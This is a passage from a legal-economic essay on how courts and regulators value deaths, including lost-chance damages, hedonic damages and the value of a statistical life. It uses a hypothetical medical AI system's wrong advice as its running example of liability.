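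The developer can also pay too much. If the mistake reduces the chance of survival from 90% to 60%, deaths among 1,000 patients rise from 100 to 400. Each of the 400 families can show that prompt treatment would probably have saved their relative, so the developer pays for all 400 deaths even though the mistake caused only 300 of them.

Some American states avoid both errors by awarding damages for the lost chance of survival. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival before the mistake, and it set full damages for his death at $875,000. The state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of that sum, $328,125. If a court awarded each of the 1,000 patients 17% of the damages for a death, the total would equal full damages for the 170 deaths.

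Other states, including Texas, reject the idea. Baroness Hale, one of the majority in *Gregg*, objected on practical grounds that if claimants with weak cases could recover part of their loss, defendants would ask to pay only part of the loss in strong cases too. Someone who now proves a 60% chance and recovers everything might then recover only 60%, and experts would have to argue about percentages in almost every injury case. That is a real drawback, but a court could work out the percentage once and use it many times in claims against a developer whose software repeats one mistake across thousands of patients.

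### Risk without illness

Wrong medical advice may leave someone healthy for now but more likely to fall ill. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating* (2007), asbestos had scarred the lungs of several workers without causing symptoms. The House of Lords held that they could not recover for the scars, the risk of future disease or their anxiety about it. If a claimant already has a compensable injury, however, an English court can award provisional damages, which cover that injury and allow the claimant to seek more if a specified disease develops.

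American courts are divided on whether to compensate people for a risk of future harm. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), residents of a New Jersey town had drunk water contaminated by a landfill. The state's highest court refused to award damages for their increased risk of disease but let them recover the cost of medical check-ups. In *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), part of a catheter had broken off and lodged in a woman's heart. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she could recover for possible future harm in proportion to its probability, even if it would probably never happen.

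If courts award damages for the risk of illness before people become ill, the developer pays while it still has money and can still fix the product. But much of the money goes to people who will never become ill, and those who do receive only a small fraction of their loss. Waiting until people become ill directs the money to them, but the developer may have closed by then.

Time limits make waiting riskier for victims. In England, a claimant normally has three years to sue, starting from the injury or from the date when they could reasonably have known about the injury and who caused it. For a child, the three years start at 18. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products, the right to sue ends ten years after the producer supplied the product, whether or not the victim knows about the harm. If courts treat medical software as a product,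 a cancer that appears in the eleventh year would fall outside the Act, though the victim could still sue for negligence.

Delay also makes a payment less important to a company. Even if it is certain to pay, a firm that expects an 8% return on its money would value a $1 million award due in 20 years at about $215,000 today. At the 2% rate used for the families, the same award would be valued at about $673,000, roughly three times as much.

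### Lives nobody can identify

Suppose a million people use the medical AI system, and 10,000 of them would have died early of bowel cancer anyway. The system sometimes tells people with warning signs to wait, which raises the number of early deaths to 10,500. Statisticians might detect the 500 extra deaths but could not say which of the 10,500 people would otherwise have lived.

The chance that the system caused any given death is 500 in 10,500, or less than 5%, so all 10,500 claims fail under the ordinary standard of proof. The developer pays nothing for the 500 deaths the system caused, a harm of $5 billion at $10 million a death.

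A court could instead make the developer pay every family in proportion to that chance. If full damages for a death were $1.74 million, the figure for the 40-year-old with a family, each family would receive about $83,000. The total would be $870 million, the same as full damages for 500 deaths. That is still only about 17% of the $5 billion, because spreading the payments solves the problem of proof without raising the low awards. The developer would also be paying 10,000 families for deaths its system did not cause, which is hard to defend as compensation.

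Software may allow a better solution than polluted water or asbestos did, because it can record the advice it gives each user. Suppose the records show that 800 of the people who died had received the wrong advice, and the medical evidence suggests that 300 of them would have died anyway. The chance that the advice caused any given death is now 500 in 800, or 62.5%. All 800 families could win, and the developer would owe about $1.39 billion. That is more than full damages for the 500 deaths, but much closer to that amount than paying nothing would be.

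The records are therefore worth a great deal to the families, and the developer gains as much if they don't exist. If the developer deletes conversations after a year, most of the cancers will appear after the evidence is gone. It may have a legitimate reason to delete them, since European and British data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal health data longer than they need it.

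## Putting a figure on the lost enjoyment of life

In most American states, a family that wins its full claim over a death gets nothing for the enjoyment of life that the dead person lost. Lawyers call compensation for this loss hedonic damages, which are separate from damages for lost earnings.

Suppose the medical AI system recommends a fatal dose to a retired widower, who dies in his sleep. He felt no pain and lost no wages, and his grown-up children's grief is their own loss. He has still lost perhaps ten years of gardening and seeing his grandchildren, and hedonic damages would pay his estate for those years. If the dose had left him alive but bedridden, he could probably have claimed for much of the same loss himself. The economist Stan Smith writes in *Hedonic Damages in Personal Injury and Wrongful Death Litigation* that most American jurisdictions compensate living claimants for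 lost enjoyment, either separately or as part of an award for disability or pain.

### From risk studies to a sum for one person

Smith first used the term "hedonic damages" as a witness in *Sherrod v. Berry* (1985), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. In December 1979 Ronald Sherrod, a 19-year-old mechanic, was giving a lift to a man who had just taken money from a shop's cash register. A police officer stopped the car and shot Sherrod, who was unarmed, in the head, killing him instantly.

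His father sued under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. Smith told the jury about roughly 15 studies of the value of life and a review that had found values between three and 30 times what a person earns. The jury awarded $300,000 for economic loss, $450,000 for the father's loss of his son's companionship, $1,700 for the funeral and $850,000 for the value of the life. The last figure was a little under three times the economic loss, just below Smith's range.

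Judge George Leighton defended the testimony. He held that the rule against speculative damages mainly concerns doubt about whether the defendant caused a loss, and that doubt about the size of the loss does not prevent recovery. He also cited the English award for loss of expectation of life, although Parliament had abolished it three years earlier. An appeals panel called Smith's testimony "invaluable" in 1987, but the full appeals court ordered a new trial in 1988 for other reasons.

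Smith and a co-author later published a textbook with a method that produces a single sum. Its sample testimony, which the same district court reproduced in *Ayers v. Robinson* (1995), values the life of a 35-year-old called Jack Doe. The method starts with what people pay for safety. If a $700 device cuts the chance of death by 1 in 5,000, then 5,000 buyers together spend $3.5 million to save one life. The economist deducts $800,000 for the average person's earnings, housework and financial security, so as to leave only the enjoyment of life, and spreads the rest over the average person's remaining 45 years:

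($3,500,000 − $800,000) ÷ 45 = $60,000 a year

Jack Doe would have lived another 40 years. After adjusting for growth and discounting, the textbook valued his lost enjoyment at $1,709,842. For a claimant who survives, a psychologist estimates the share of enjoyment lost to the injury, and the economist multiplies the annual figure by that share.

*Hedonic Damages Cases Involving Stan Smith from 1985 to the Present* (Ireland, 2023) reports that Smith was using $131,199 a year by 2018. Thomas Ireland is an economist who worked for the defence in some of the cases he lists. The table applies that annual figure to three victims of the medical AI system, using a 2% discount rate. It assumes that the man of 40 and the child would have lived to 80 and the man of 75 to 85, and that the state allows $500,000 for grief and lost companionship.

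| Victim | Award without hedonic damages | Lost enjoyment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 40 with a family | $1.74 million | $3.59 million | $5.33 million |
| Child of ten | $515,000 | $4.92 million | $5.43 million |
| Married man of 75 | $635,000 | $1.18 million | $1.81 million |

Counting lost enjoyment of life raises the child's award from less than a third of the 40-year-old's to slightly more than the 40-year-old's. If every family sued and won, the developer would expect to pay about $53,000 a year for the risk to the 40-year-old, instead of $17,400, but would still not buy the $60,000 safeguard. A judge in a 2020 case gave Smith's starting value for a life as $4.6 million, which is less than half of Viscusi's $10 million.

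### Why many judges exclude the testimony

In October 1985 a taxi hit six-year-old Brian Mercado in a museum car park in Chicago. His mother blamed the accident for his severe mental and emotional problems. A neuropsychologist estimated that he had lost 66% to 83% of his capacity to experience life, and Smith valued that loss at $2.2 million to $2.8 million.

In *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1991), district court judge James Zagel refused to let the jury hear the figure. He asked whether experts using the method would agree with one another and whether anyone could check their answers. Economists disagreed about which studies to count, and most results ranged from less than $100,000 to more than $12 million. He also pointed out that the studies added up the choices of ordinary people, who know no more about the value of life than jurors do. The jury awarded $79,000 for medical costs and pain, apparently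 because it believed a kindergarten teacher who said that Brian's problems had started before the accident.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, upheld Zagel's ruling in *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1992). Its judges doubted that the studies measure the value of life at all. People buy air bags partly because of advertising, and some who want one cannot afford it. A police officer may accept a dangerous job out of civic duty. Spending on safety may also show how cautious people are rather than how much they value their lives, since almost anyone would hand over their wallet to a robber who threatened to kill them. The judges held that Zagel was entitled to exclude the method, but they did not call it worthless.

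Judge Milton Shadur was harsher in *Ayers*, which concerned another fatal police shooting. The $3.5 million in Smith's textbook came from studies with estimates between $450,000 and $8.5 million, by what Shadur called "eyeballing". The economist Ted Miller had reached a narrower range in a review, but partly by dividing 12 of the high results by three and discarding seven studies. Shadur also objected that the method adjusted for little besides the victim's age. "Regulators deal in averages," he said, "while courts deal with specific cases." A jury has to value the life of one particular person, who may have been ill, lonely or unusually happy.

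That is a good objection if the money is meant to compensate, but it matters much less for deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard does not know which patient will die. *Hedonic Damages for Wrongful Death* (1990), a note in the Georgetown Law Journal, proposed awarding the average value for everyone the activity puts at risk. This would save the cost of arguing about each victim and weaken the incentive to impose risks on people with low incomes.

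The wide range of results is a more serious problem. Viscusi replies that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so studies of different groups ought to give different values. He is probably right that some of the spread reflects real differences, but that does not help a court choose a figure. Zagel left open the possibility that a legislature could use the studies to write a table of damages. A table would at least treat victims of the same age alike and let a developer look up the damages for a death in advance.

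Viscusi defends the studies but rejects how Smith and others use them in court. The $3.5 million is a rate at which people trade money for tiny changes in risk, while lifetime earnings are an actual sum, so subtracting the earnings from the $3.5 million does not give the price of enjoyment. He also objects to the percentages for injured people. If someone's well-being falls from 9 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale, an economist may claim half the value of a life, but few people would consider the fall as bad as a 50% chance of dying.

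He suspects that lawyers mainly want jurors to hear a large number. Jurors who doubt an expert's figure of $5 million may compromise and award $2.5 million. Smith argues that expert guidance could just as well lower awards, because a jury left to guess cannot award less than zero but has no upper limit. Some judges have given his figures little weight. In a 1995 Nebraska case, according to Ireland, a trial judge heard Smith value one claimant's loss at $2.4 million to $2.8 million and awarded $300,000. The state's highest court still reversed the decision, partly because the judge had admitted Smith's testimony.

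Most federal judges now exclude these calculations. In New Mexico, federal judges have often let Smith explain the idea of hedonic damages but not give a dollar figure. Federal judges in Nevada admitted his figures in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and one of them thought that without such evidence a jury's award would probably be arbitrary. Where the law allows hedonic damages, jurors can still award them without hearing from an expert, but they have to choose a number themselves.

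### Where an estate can recover

Few states let them choose one after a death. When the federal appeals court for the western states declined to rehear the Ninth Circuit's *Fermin Valenzuela v. City of Anaheim* in 2022, a dissenting judge counted 44 states besides California that ban hedonic damages for the dead. That leaves five, and state law points to these:

- Arkansas, where a 2001 statute lets an estate sue for "loss of life". The state's highest court considered it in *Durham v. Marberry* (2004), which appears in AAEFE's *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury*, a list for forensic economists.
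- Connecticut, under *Katsetos v. Nolan* (1976), which Smith Economics' *Hedonic Damages in Wrongful Death Cases* describes.
- Hawaii, under *Castro v. Melchor* (2018).
- New Hampshire, under *Marcotte v. Timberlane/Hampstead School District* (1999).
- New Mexico, under *Romero v. Byers* (1994).

Georgia is arguably a sixth, because its statute awards the "full value of the life" and its courts include more than earnings in that value. Smith's list from the 1990s also included Mississippi. In 2002, the state's courts were still hearing an appeal over a hedonic award for a road death, *Choctaw Maid Farms Inc. v. Elizabeth F. Hailey*, but its legislature has since barred recovery for enjoyment lost through death.

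Federal civil rights claims can override a state's ban on damages for loss of life. Fermin Valenzuela died after police in Anaheim, California, restrained him. Horvitz & Levy's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Plaintiff in Civil Rights Action Can Pursue Loss* (2021) reports that the jury awarded $13.2 million, including $3.6 million for the loss of his life. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Valenzuela v. City of Anaheim* (2021), and two weeks later it upheld $1.8 million for the loss of another man's life in *Craig v. Petropulos* (2021).

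Federal appeals courts disagree about whether damages under section 1983 can cover the enjoyment of life that a person loses by dying. *Application for Extension of Time to File Petition for Writ of Cert* (2022), filed with the US Supreme Court by the defendants in *Craig*, summarises the two positions. In *Bell v. City of Milwaukee* (1984), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that banning these damages gives police officers an incentive to kill people rather than injure them. In *Frontier Insurance v. Blaty* (2006), the Sixth Circuit held that the loss is not "actual", because the dead person never consciously experiences it. Section 1983 covers people who act with state authority, so a private AI developer would rarely face such a claim, and families suing one usually have to rely on state law.

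### The largest loss in a death

The reasoning in *Bell* applies to companies as well as police officers, since most states don't award damages for lost enjoyment of life if the patient dies. According to Smith, Miller's review found that the total value people place on a life is about five times the value of their earnings and other work. If that is roughly right, a court that counts only the economic loss leaves about four-fifths of the total loss uncompensated.

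People put a price on a risk of death before anyone dies, so the Sixth Circuit's point that the dead experience nothing does not refute this argument. A healthy person would pay to avoid even a painless death in their sleep.

### Why nobody would buy this insurance

Viscusi accepts that people place a high value on avoiding death, but he denies that their survivors should receive that value in damages. Compensation works like insurance, because it moves money from ordinary times to the time after an accident. Hardly anyone buys $5 million of life insurance, and he asks whether a consumer facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from a product would pay $500 more for it so that their survivors would receive that amount.

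Suppose the 40-year-old with a family has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the medical AI system this year, and an insurer charges only the expected payout. Cover of $1.24 million, enough to replace the support his family would lose, costs him $124. Raising the cover to $10 million costs another $876.

Suppose a dollar he keeps gives him one unit of satisfaction. He values a dollar for his family after his death at three units while they are short of money, and at half a unit once they have replaced his income. With the first $124 of premium, he gives up 124 units for an expected benefit of 372, so he buys the policy. With the next $876, he would give up 876 units for an expected benefit of 438, so he refuses the extra cover. Yet if he values his life at $10 million, he would pay $1,000 to remove the risk altogether, because that money would keep him alive.

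An award of $10 million to his family has the same effect as the insurance policy he would have refused. If he is the developer's customer, he also helps pay for it, because the developer will add the expected cost of damages to its price. This is a convincing objection to hedonic damages as compensation, though it is weaker when the victim is a bystander who never bought the product. The extra $876 may also be worth charging if it persuades the developer to remove the risk, since nobody then has to pay it.

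Viscusi would use the value of life mainly in the Hand formula, to decide whether a company was careless. He thinks the value might also help set punitive damages.

Michael Pressman, in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, wants to keep hedonic damages for deterrence but stop basing them on what people pay for safety, which depends partly on their wealth. He would instead measure the happiness the victim lost and charge the injurer enough to reduce their own happiness by the same amount. A billionaire would therefore pay more than a nurse for causing the same death. This method is hard to apply to a company, which has no happiness to lose.

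### Whether money can measure a life

Some writers object to all these calculations because they think life and money have no common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that refusing to compare a friendship with money is part of having a friend. The legal scholar Margaret Radin, in *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993), argued that some injuries have no equivalent in money, so paying for them cannot put them right. She did not conclude that courts should award nothing. A payment can show respect for the victim's rights and recognise that the defendant did wrong, even if nobody claims it equals the loss. But that purpose does not determine the amount, and either England's £15,120 or a $50 million verdict might serve it.

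Judges have felt the same discomfort. *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages*, from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, quotes *Transco Leasing v. United States* (1990), in which an appeals court called life "priceless" and admitted to feeling "more than a little ghoulish" when it put a price on lost love. Jurors may react more strongly. Viscusi had nearly 500 people eligible for jury service read about companies that had weighed safety costs against lives. Participants were somewhat more likely to punish a company that valued a life at $3 million, which they were told was the government's figure, than one that used $200,000.

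The usual reply is that a charge on the injurer only has to be large enough to make the injurer take the right precautions, even if it doesn't equal the value of the life. The developer in the running example can spend $60,000 to remove a 1 in 100 chance of a death, or $6 million per death prevented. If it declines because of the cost, it has implicitly valued preventing a death at less than $6 million. A court that refuses to name a figure leaves the choice to the developer. Viscusi adds that his figures come from the choices people make about small risks to themselves, not from an economist's opinion of what their lives are worth.

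This reply justifies charging the developer, but it does not make the charge full compensation, and Radin's objection to that idea stands. It also does not show that the developer was entitled to impose the risk. Unlike a worker who takes a more dangerous job for an extra $500 a year, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has not agreed to accept risk for money. Some risks may be wrong to impose at any price, and the law has to forbid those.

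The reply also works best when the risk to each person is small. If the 1 in 100 chance of a death is spread across 10,000 patients, each faces a one-in-a-million risk, and a value based on small risks fits well. If one patient faces the whole risk, the same value gives a charge of $100,000. Viscusi points out that people demand more money per unit of risk as the danger grows, and that no sum may be enough when death is certain. That patient would probably want more than $100,000, so the charge would be too low.

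## Using the value of life that regulators use

Regulators have to price deaths before they happen. When the US Department of Transportation considers requiring a new safety feature in cars, it multiplies the number of deaths the feature would prevent by the value of a statistical life, or VSL, and compares the result with the feature's cost. Many judges will not let an expert use the VSL to calculate damages for one person's lost enjoyment of life, but a legislature or court that wanted damages to deter harm could still start from it.

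The VSL is an amount of money divided by a change in risk. Suppose a faulty product gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent what is, on average, one death:

$1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million

Nobody in the group pays more than $1,420, and nobody learns whose life the money saved. The life is "statistical" in that sense. British and Canadian officials often speak of the "value of a prevented fatality" instead, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, because people so often misunderstand the older name. (The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.)

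### Wages and surveys

A small reduction in the risk of death has no listed price, so economists have to infer one, often from wages. They collect data on workers' pay and on death rates in each industry and occupation, adjust for factors such as education, experience and union membership, and treat the remaining difference in pay as the price of the added risk. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) gives the example of workers who need an extra $900 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $9 million.

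Wage studies have the advantage of using decisions people actually made. But workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and a dangerous job may also be dirty, loud or far from home, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra pay is for the danger. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes an Australian study whose results ranged from A$9.7 million to A$34.9 million depending on the statistical model. Published results may also be unrepresentative if researchers and journals favour some findings over others. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) settles on $9.6 million for the United States, drawing on earlier reviews that corrected for this bias.

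Wage studies also leave out children and retired people, and they mostly measure the risk of a sudden accident. Their estimates are therefore better suited to a worker hit by a self-driving car than to a pensioner whose cancer a chatbot misses.

Surveys can cover both cases. A researcher might ask people how much they would pay for a measure that would prevent one death a year in an imagined city of 10,000. Or the researcher might offer the measure to different groups at different prices and see how many people in each group accept. The weakness of surveys is that respondents don't actually have to pay.

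People also find small probabilities hard to think about. Someone who would pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk should pay nearly $1,500 to remove a 3 in 10,000 risk. If they offer only $600, their first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and their second implies $2 million, so neither figure is very believable. A scope test checks whether people offer suitably more to remove larger risks, and the OECD notes that researchers can use it to screen out weak studies.

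The value of a statistical life (VSL) can depend on how the question is worded. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $25 to eliminate an existing 1 in 100,000 risk, which implies a VSL of $2.5 million, but would demand $100 to accept a new one, which implies $10 million. A developer that releases a dangerous system imposes a new risk, so the second question seems closer to what damages should measure, and a figure from the first would be too low. Sunstein thinks the problem largely disappears in wage studies, because the same $600 is extra pay for workers who take the risk and pay given up by those who refuse it.

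### Current official values

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current version took effect in March 2026, gives the highest of the main official figures, $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has used the same method since 2013, and its adjustments for prices and real incomes have raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012. A damages cap fixed in dollars, like Wisconsin's, becomes a smaller share of the VSL every year.

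Other organisations use lower figures. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* bases its values on a statistical review of studies from around the world, and The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) gives the figure for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

| Who uses or recommends it | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|
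| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million (2025) |
| US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for adults | about $13 million (2024 guidance, since withdrawn) |
| EPA | roughly $11.7 million |
| OECD, for the United States | $8.5 million (2022 prices) |
| OECD, for the European Union | $8.4 million (2022 prices) |
| New Zealand Transport Agency | NZ$12.5 million (2023) |
| Treasury Board of Canada | C$8 million (2020 prices) |
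| UK Department for Transport | a little over £2 million |

Some of these gaps have little to do with how much people value safety. New Zealand's transport agency used NZ$5 million in 2022 and more than doubled that in 2023, while other parts of the same government kept lower figures. Britain's value is a small fraction of the American one, although the OECD's recommended values for the United States and the European Union are almost equal. American agencies have historically relied on wage studies and European ones on surveys. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* found that surveys asking people directly what they would pay gave results about $2 million lower than wage studies, so the difference in method explains at most part of the gap between Britain and the United States.

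The choice of figure matters less for the medical AI system than this range suggests. With a 1 in 100 chance of a death each year, the expected harm is $142,000 at the Department of Transportation's value and $85,000 at the OECD's value for the United States. Either value would justify buying the $60,000 safeguard, though the British figure would not.

All the American figures are also far above the damages a court would probably award. The 40-year-old's family would get $1.74 million, about 12% of the Department of Transportation's value, and the ten-year-old's parents would get less than 4%.

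### The EPA's change in 2026

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on some deaths. It announced in its economic analysis of a gas turbine rule (EPA, 2026) that it would no longer monetise the benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, until it had more confidence in its models. It will still estimate the emissions. The agency argued that its past figures had given the public a false sense of precision. They relied partly on an average benefit per ton of pollution, regardless of its source, and on uncertain evidence about the health effects of air that already meets national standards.

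Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the EPA could show uncertainty by publishing ranges, as it had for decades. They add that costs are uncertain too, yet the agency still reports them in dollars. Hubbell led the team that built the EPA's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending his own work, but the point about costs is good. The turbine analysis estimates that the rule will save operators between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, but it gives no dollar figure for health effects.

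An EPA spokesperson told Planet Detroit that not monetising an effect on health does not mean ignoring it. That is true in principle, but an official comparing two columns of figures can easily treat a blank as zero. The harm left out can be large. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future in November 2026, estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of harm through air pollution.

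The change covers only two pollutants, so it does not abolish the VSL, even at the EPA. Most of the agency's objections concern how many people the pollution kills. Those objections don't apply when a court already knows that an AI system has killed someone.

### Age and life-years

A single VSL treats the death of a ten-year-old and the death of a 75-year-old as equally bad. Some economists would rather count the years lost, using the value of a statistical life-year. The usual way to find it is to spread the VSL over the years an average person has left. If $14.2 million is the right value for a 40-year-old who would have lived to 80, and we discount future years at 2%, each year is worth about $519,000. Applying that amount to the other victims of the medical AI system gives very different results:

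| Victim | Years lost | Single VSL | Value using life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of ten | 70 | $14.2 million | $19.5 million |
| Man of 40 | 40 | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| Man of 75 | 10 | $14.2 million | $4.7 million |

Counting life-years makes most sense when an injury hastens a death that was already close. If bad advice shortens a very ill patient's life by six months, the harm is still $14.2 million under the single VSL, but about $260,000 under the life-year method. But the life-year method assumes that a year is worth the same at every age. The OECD points to research suggesting that older people value each remaining year more than young adults do, perhaps because they have fewer left. If so, $4.7 million is too low for the 75-year-old man.

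The evidence on what older people will pay to reduce their risk of death is mixed. One American study compared house prices in places with different death rates. It found that a 67-year-old would pay at most $3,453 a year to cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, and an 87-year-old at most $629. Those amounts imply VSLs of about $3.5 million and $630,000. But a survey in Beijing found no link between age and the VSL. The OECD advises governments not to adjust the VSL for age.

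Assigning a lower value to older people's lives is also politically difficult. In 2003 the EPA did this for people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and critics attacked it as a "senior discount". Federal agencies have avoided the idea since.

Britain uses both a value for a whole life and a value for a year of life. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, values a year of life in full health, known as a quality-adjusted life-year or QALY, at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. It gives no value for a prevented fatality. Forty such years come to about £2.1 million at the 1.5% discount rate the Treasury uses for health, which is close to the transport department's figure for a whole life. The Health and Safety Executive's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* concluded that there were too few British studies to derive a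 value for a life-year without the adjustment for health, and that only a new survey could supply one.

### Should a child's life count double?

In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and cots, issued guidance that set the value of a statistical life for anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages.

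The case for doubling came mainly from surveys, which had found that parents would pay more to reduce a risk to their child than to reduce the same risk to themselves. Children also have more years to lose, but this alone would not justify a doubling. In the table above, the child's extra years raise the value by 37%, and would raise it by 75% without discounting.

The Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026) that it withdrew the guidance mainly because the evidence was thin. The 2018 review behind the guidance used only four studies, half of them from outside the United States, and some of the differences they found between adults and children could have been due to chance. The studies also dealt with cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, which are not much like the harm a dangerous toy causes. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the review, had warned the Commission that the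 research was too uncertain to support doubling in its main results.

Critics also objected that, under the guidance, the value of protecting someone would fall by half on their 18th birthday and then stay the same until they died. Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi suspected that the real purpose was to make weak rules look worthwhile. Suppose a new standard for cots would cost $150 million and save ten babies. At $13 million per baby, the benefits are $130 million and the standard fails a cost-benefit test. At $26 million, the benefits are $260 million and it passes. The Commission feared that courts would strike down rules that depended on the doubling.

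These are good reasons not to make $26 million the main figure. They are weaker objections to what the guidance apparently did, because the Commission's notice describes the doubling as a sensitivity analysis, a second calculation that shows whether the answer changes under a different assumption. Analysts usually do one because the evidence is uncertain. Applying the single value to children is also an assumption, because children have no income to trade for safety and nobody has measured what they would pay.

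The dispute hardly matters for damages yet, because both sides would value the ten-year-old's death at $13 million or more, while the parents' award in the example is $515,000.

### Rich and poor victims

People with more money pay more for safety. When comparing countries, the OECD recommends assuming that the VSL rises in proportion to income. In the OECD's summary, the average VSL for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million, compared with $8.5 million for the United States. A developer that paid these amounts for deaths would have much less reason to fix a system that endangered people in Kenya than one that endangered people in the United States.

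Within the United States, federal agencies use one value for everyone. Sunstein (2023) argues in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that this can help or hurt poor people, depending on who pays for safety. He imagines poor people with a VSL of $1 million, rich people with a VSL of $20 million and a government that uses an average of $10 million. If the government requires a car feature that removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and costs each buyer $100, poor buyers pay $100 for something worth $10 to them. If richer people or taxpayers cover the cost, poor people gain.

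The same test applies to the medical AI system. Suppose it has 10,000 patients, each with a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the developer passes on the $60,000 cost of the safeguard at $6 a patient. A patient with a VSL of $1 million would pay only $1 for the safeguard, and might reasonably prefer a cheaper and slightly riskier system. That objection doesn't apply if the hospital or an insurer pays. Nor does it apply to bystanders, who don't pay for the safeguard or benefit from a lower price without it.

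A single value therefore seems better for most damages claims, at least within one country. Sunstein would accept different values when the people protected pay the whole cost and understand the risk, but a court would struggle to work out how much of a developer's costs each group of customers pays.

### What the figure leaves out

Hubbell and Krupnick write that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life". The rate breaks down when the risk is large. Suppose the 40-year-old, who earns $80,000 a year, would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. All his wages for the next 27 years are worth about $1.66 million today, before tax and before he has bought any food. If he kept paying at the same rate for larger risks, he would soon run out of money:

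| Risk of death he avoids | Payment at the same rate | Share of all his future wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | 86% |
| Certain death | $14.2 million | 857% |

He cannot pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, however much he wants to live. This does not make the VSL wrong, because the $14.2 million is the total that 10,000 people would pay together. His life may also be worth more than he could raise, since he might refuse any sum to give it up.

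According to Sunstein, the risks that regulators value usually lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If someone knows that an AI system has put them in much greater danger, that risk is outside the range, and a risk to the whole human race is even further outside it.

The VSL also leaves out the value that relatives place on a person's life. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) defines it as people's willingness to exchange their own income for reductions in their own risk. A father's VSL therefore doesn't include what his daughter would pay to keep him alive. The OECD says that analysts should also add the costs of treatment and hospital care separately. For both reasons, $14.2 million understates the full harm of a death.

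However, a court could not simply add the family's whole award to the regulators' figure. A father deciding how much to spend on a safer car probably already considers how his children would live without his wages, so adding their $1.24 million of lost support would count some of the same loss twice. There is a stronger case for adding damages for their grief, though he may have considered that too.

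## Raising the payment for one death to the level that deters

Courts and regulators value the same death very differently. Here are the likely awards for three victims of the medical AI system, in a state that allows $500,000 for grief and lost companionship, alongside the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL).

| Victim | Court award | Regulators' value | Shortfall | Award as a share of the value |
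|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 40 with a family | $1.74 million | $14.2 million | $12.46 million | 12% |
| Child of ten | $515,000 | $14.2 million | $13.69 million | 3.6% |
| Married man of 75 | $635,000 | $14.2 million | $13.57 million | 4.5% |

Counting life-years would cut the shortfall for the 75-year-old to about $4.1 million and raise the child's to about $19 million.

If courts awarded the full $14.2 million and half of the deaths led to a successful claim, the developer would expect to pay $71,000 a year, compared with $8,700 or less at present, so it would buy the $60,000 safeguard.

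### Adding the victim's own loss

Posner and Sunstein noticed that most courts ignore the victim's own loss, while agencies ignore the relatives' grief and lost support.

To see what courts award, they took cases from a database of verdicts and settlements and excluded punitive damages and payments for the victim's pain before death. The mean award was $3.1 million and the median was $1.1 million, while most agencies valued a life at $5 million to $6.5 million. One family in New York received $10,000 for a 77-year-old who died in a collision with a train. A death in an Illinois car crash brought $18.2 million, perhaps because the driver was on drugs and the jury wanted to punish him. A nine-month-old's death brought $7.5 million in Ohio, and a nine-year-old's brought $276,000 in Texas.

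The cases in the database were not a random sample, but a random sample from 2001 had a similar mean, about $3.8 million, and a median of $961,000. For a developer with many users, the mean matters more than the median, because a few huge verdicts partly make up for many small ones. Even the mean was well below the agencies' figures.

Posner and Sunstein would have courts calculate damages like this:

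damages = (what people would pay to avoid the risk ÷ the risk) + the survivors' losses

The first part is the VSL. For a spouse's grief, they suggest starting at about $500,000. This comes from a study of reported happiness, which found that a widowed person would need roughly $100,000 more a year to be as happy as a married one, and from their assumption that the difference lasts five years. They would often award less for lost support than courts do now, because a surviving spouse may find work and no longer shares an income with the person who died. In their example, the survivor's living costs rise by $5,000 a year for three years. On those figures, the 40-year-old's wife would receive about $14.7 million.

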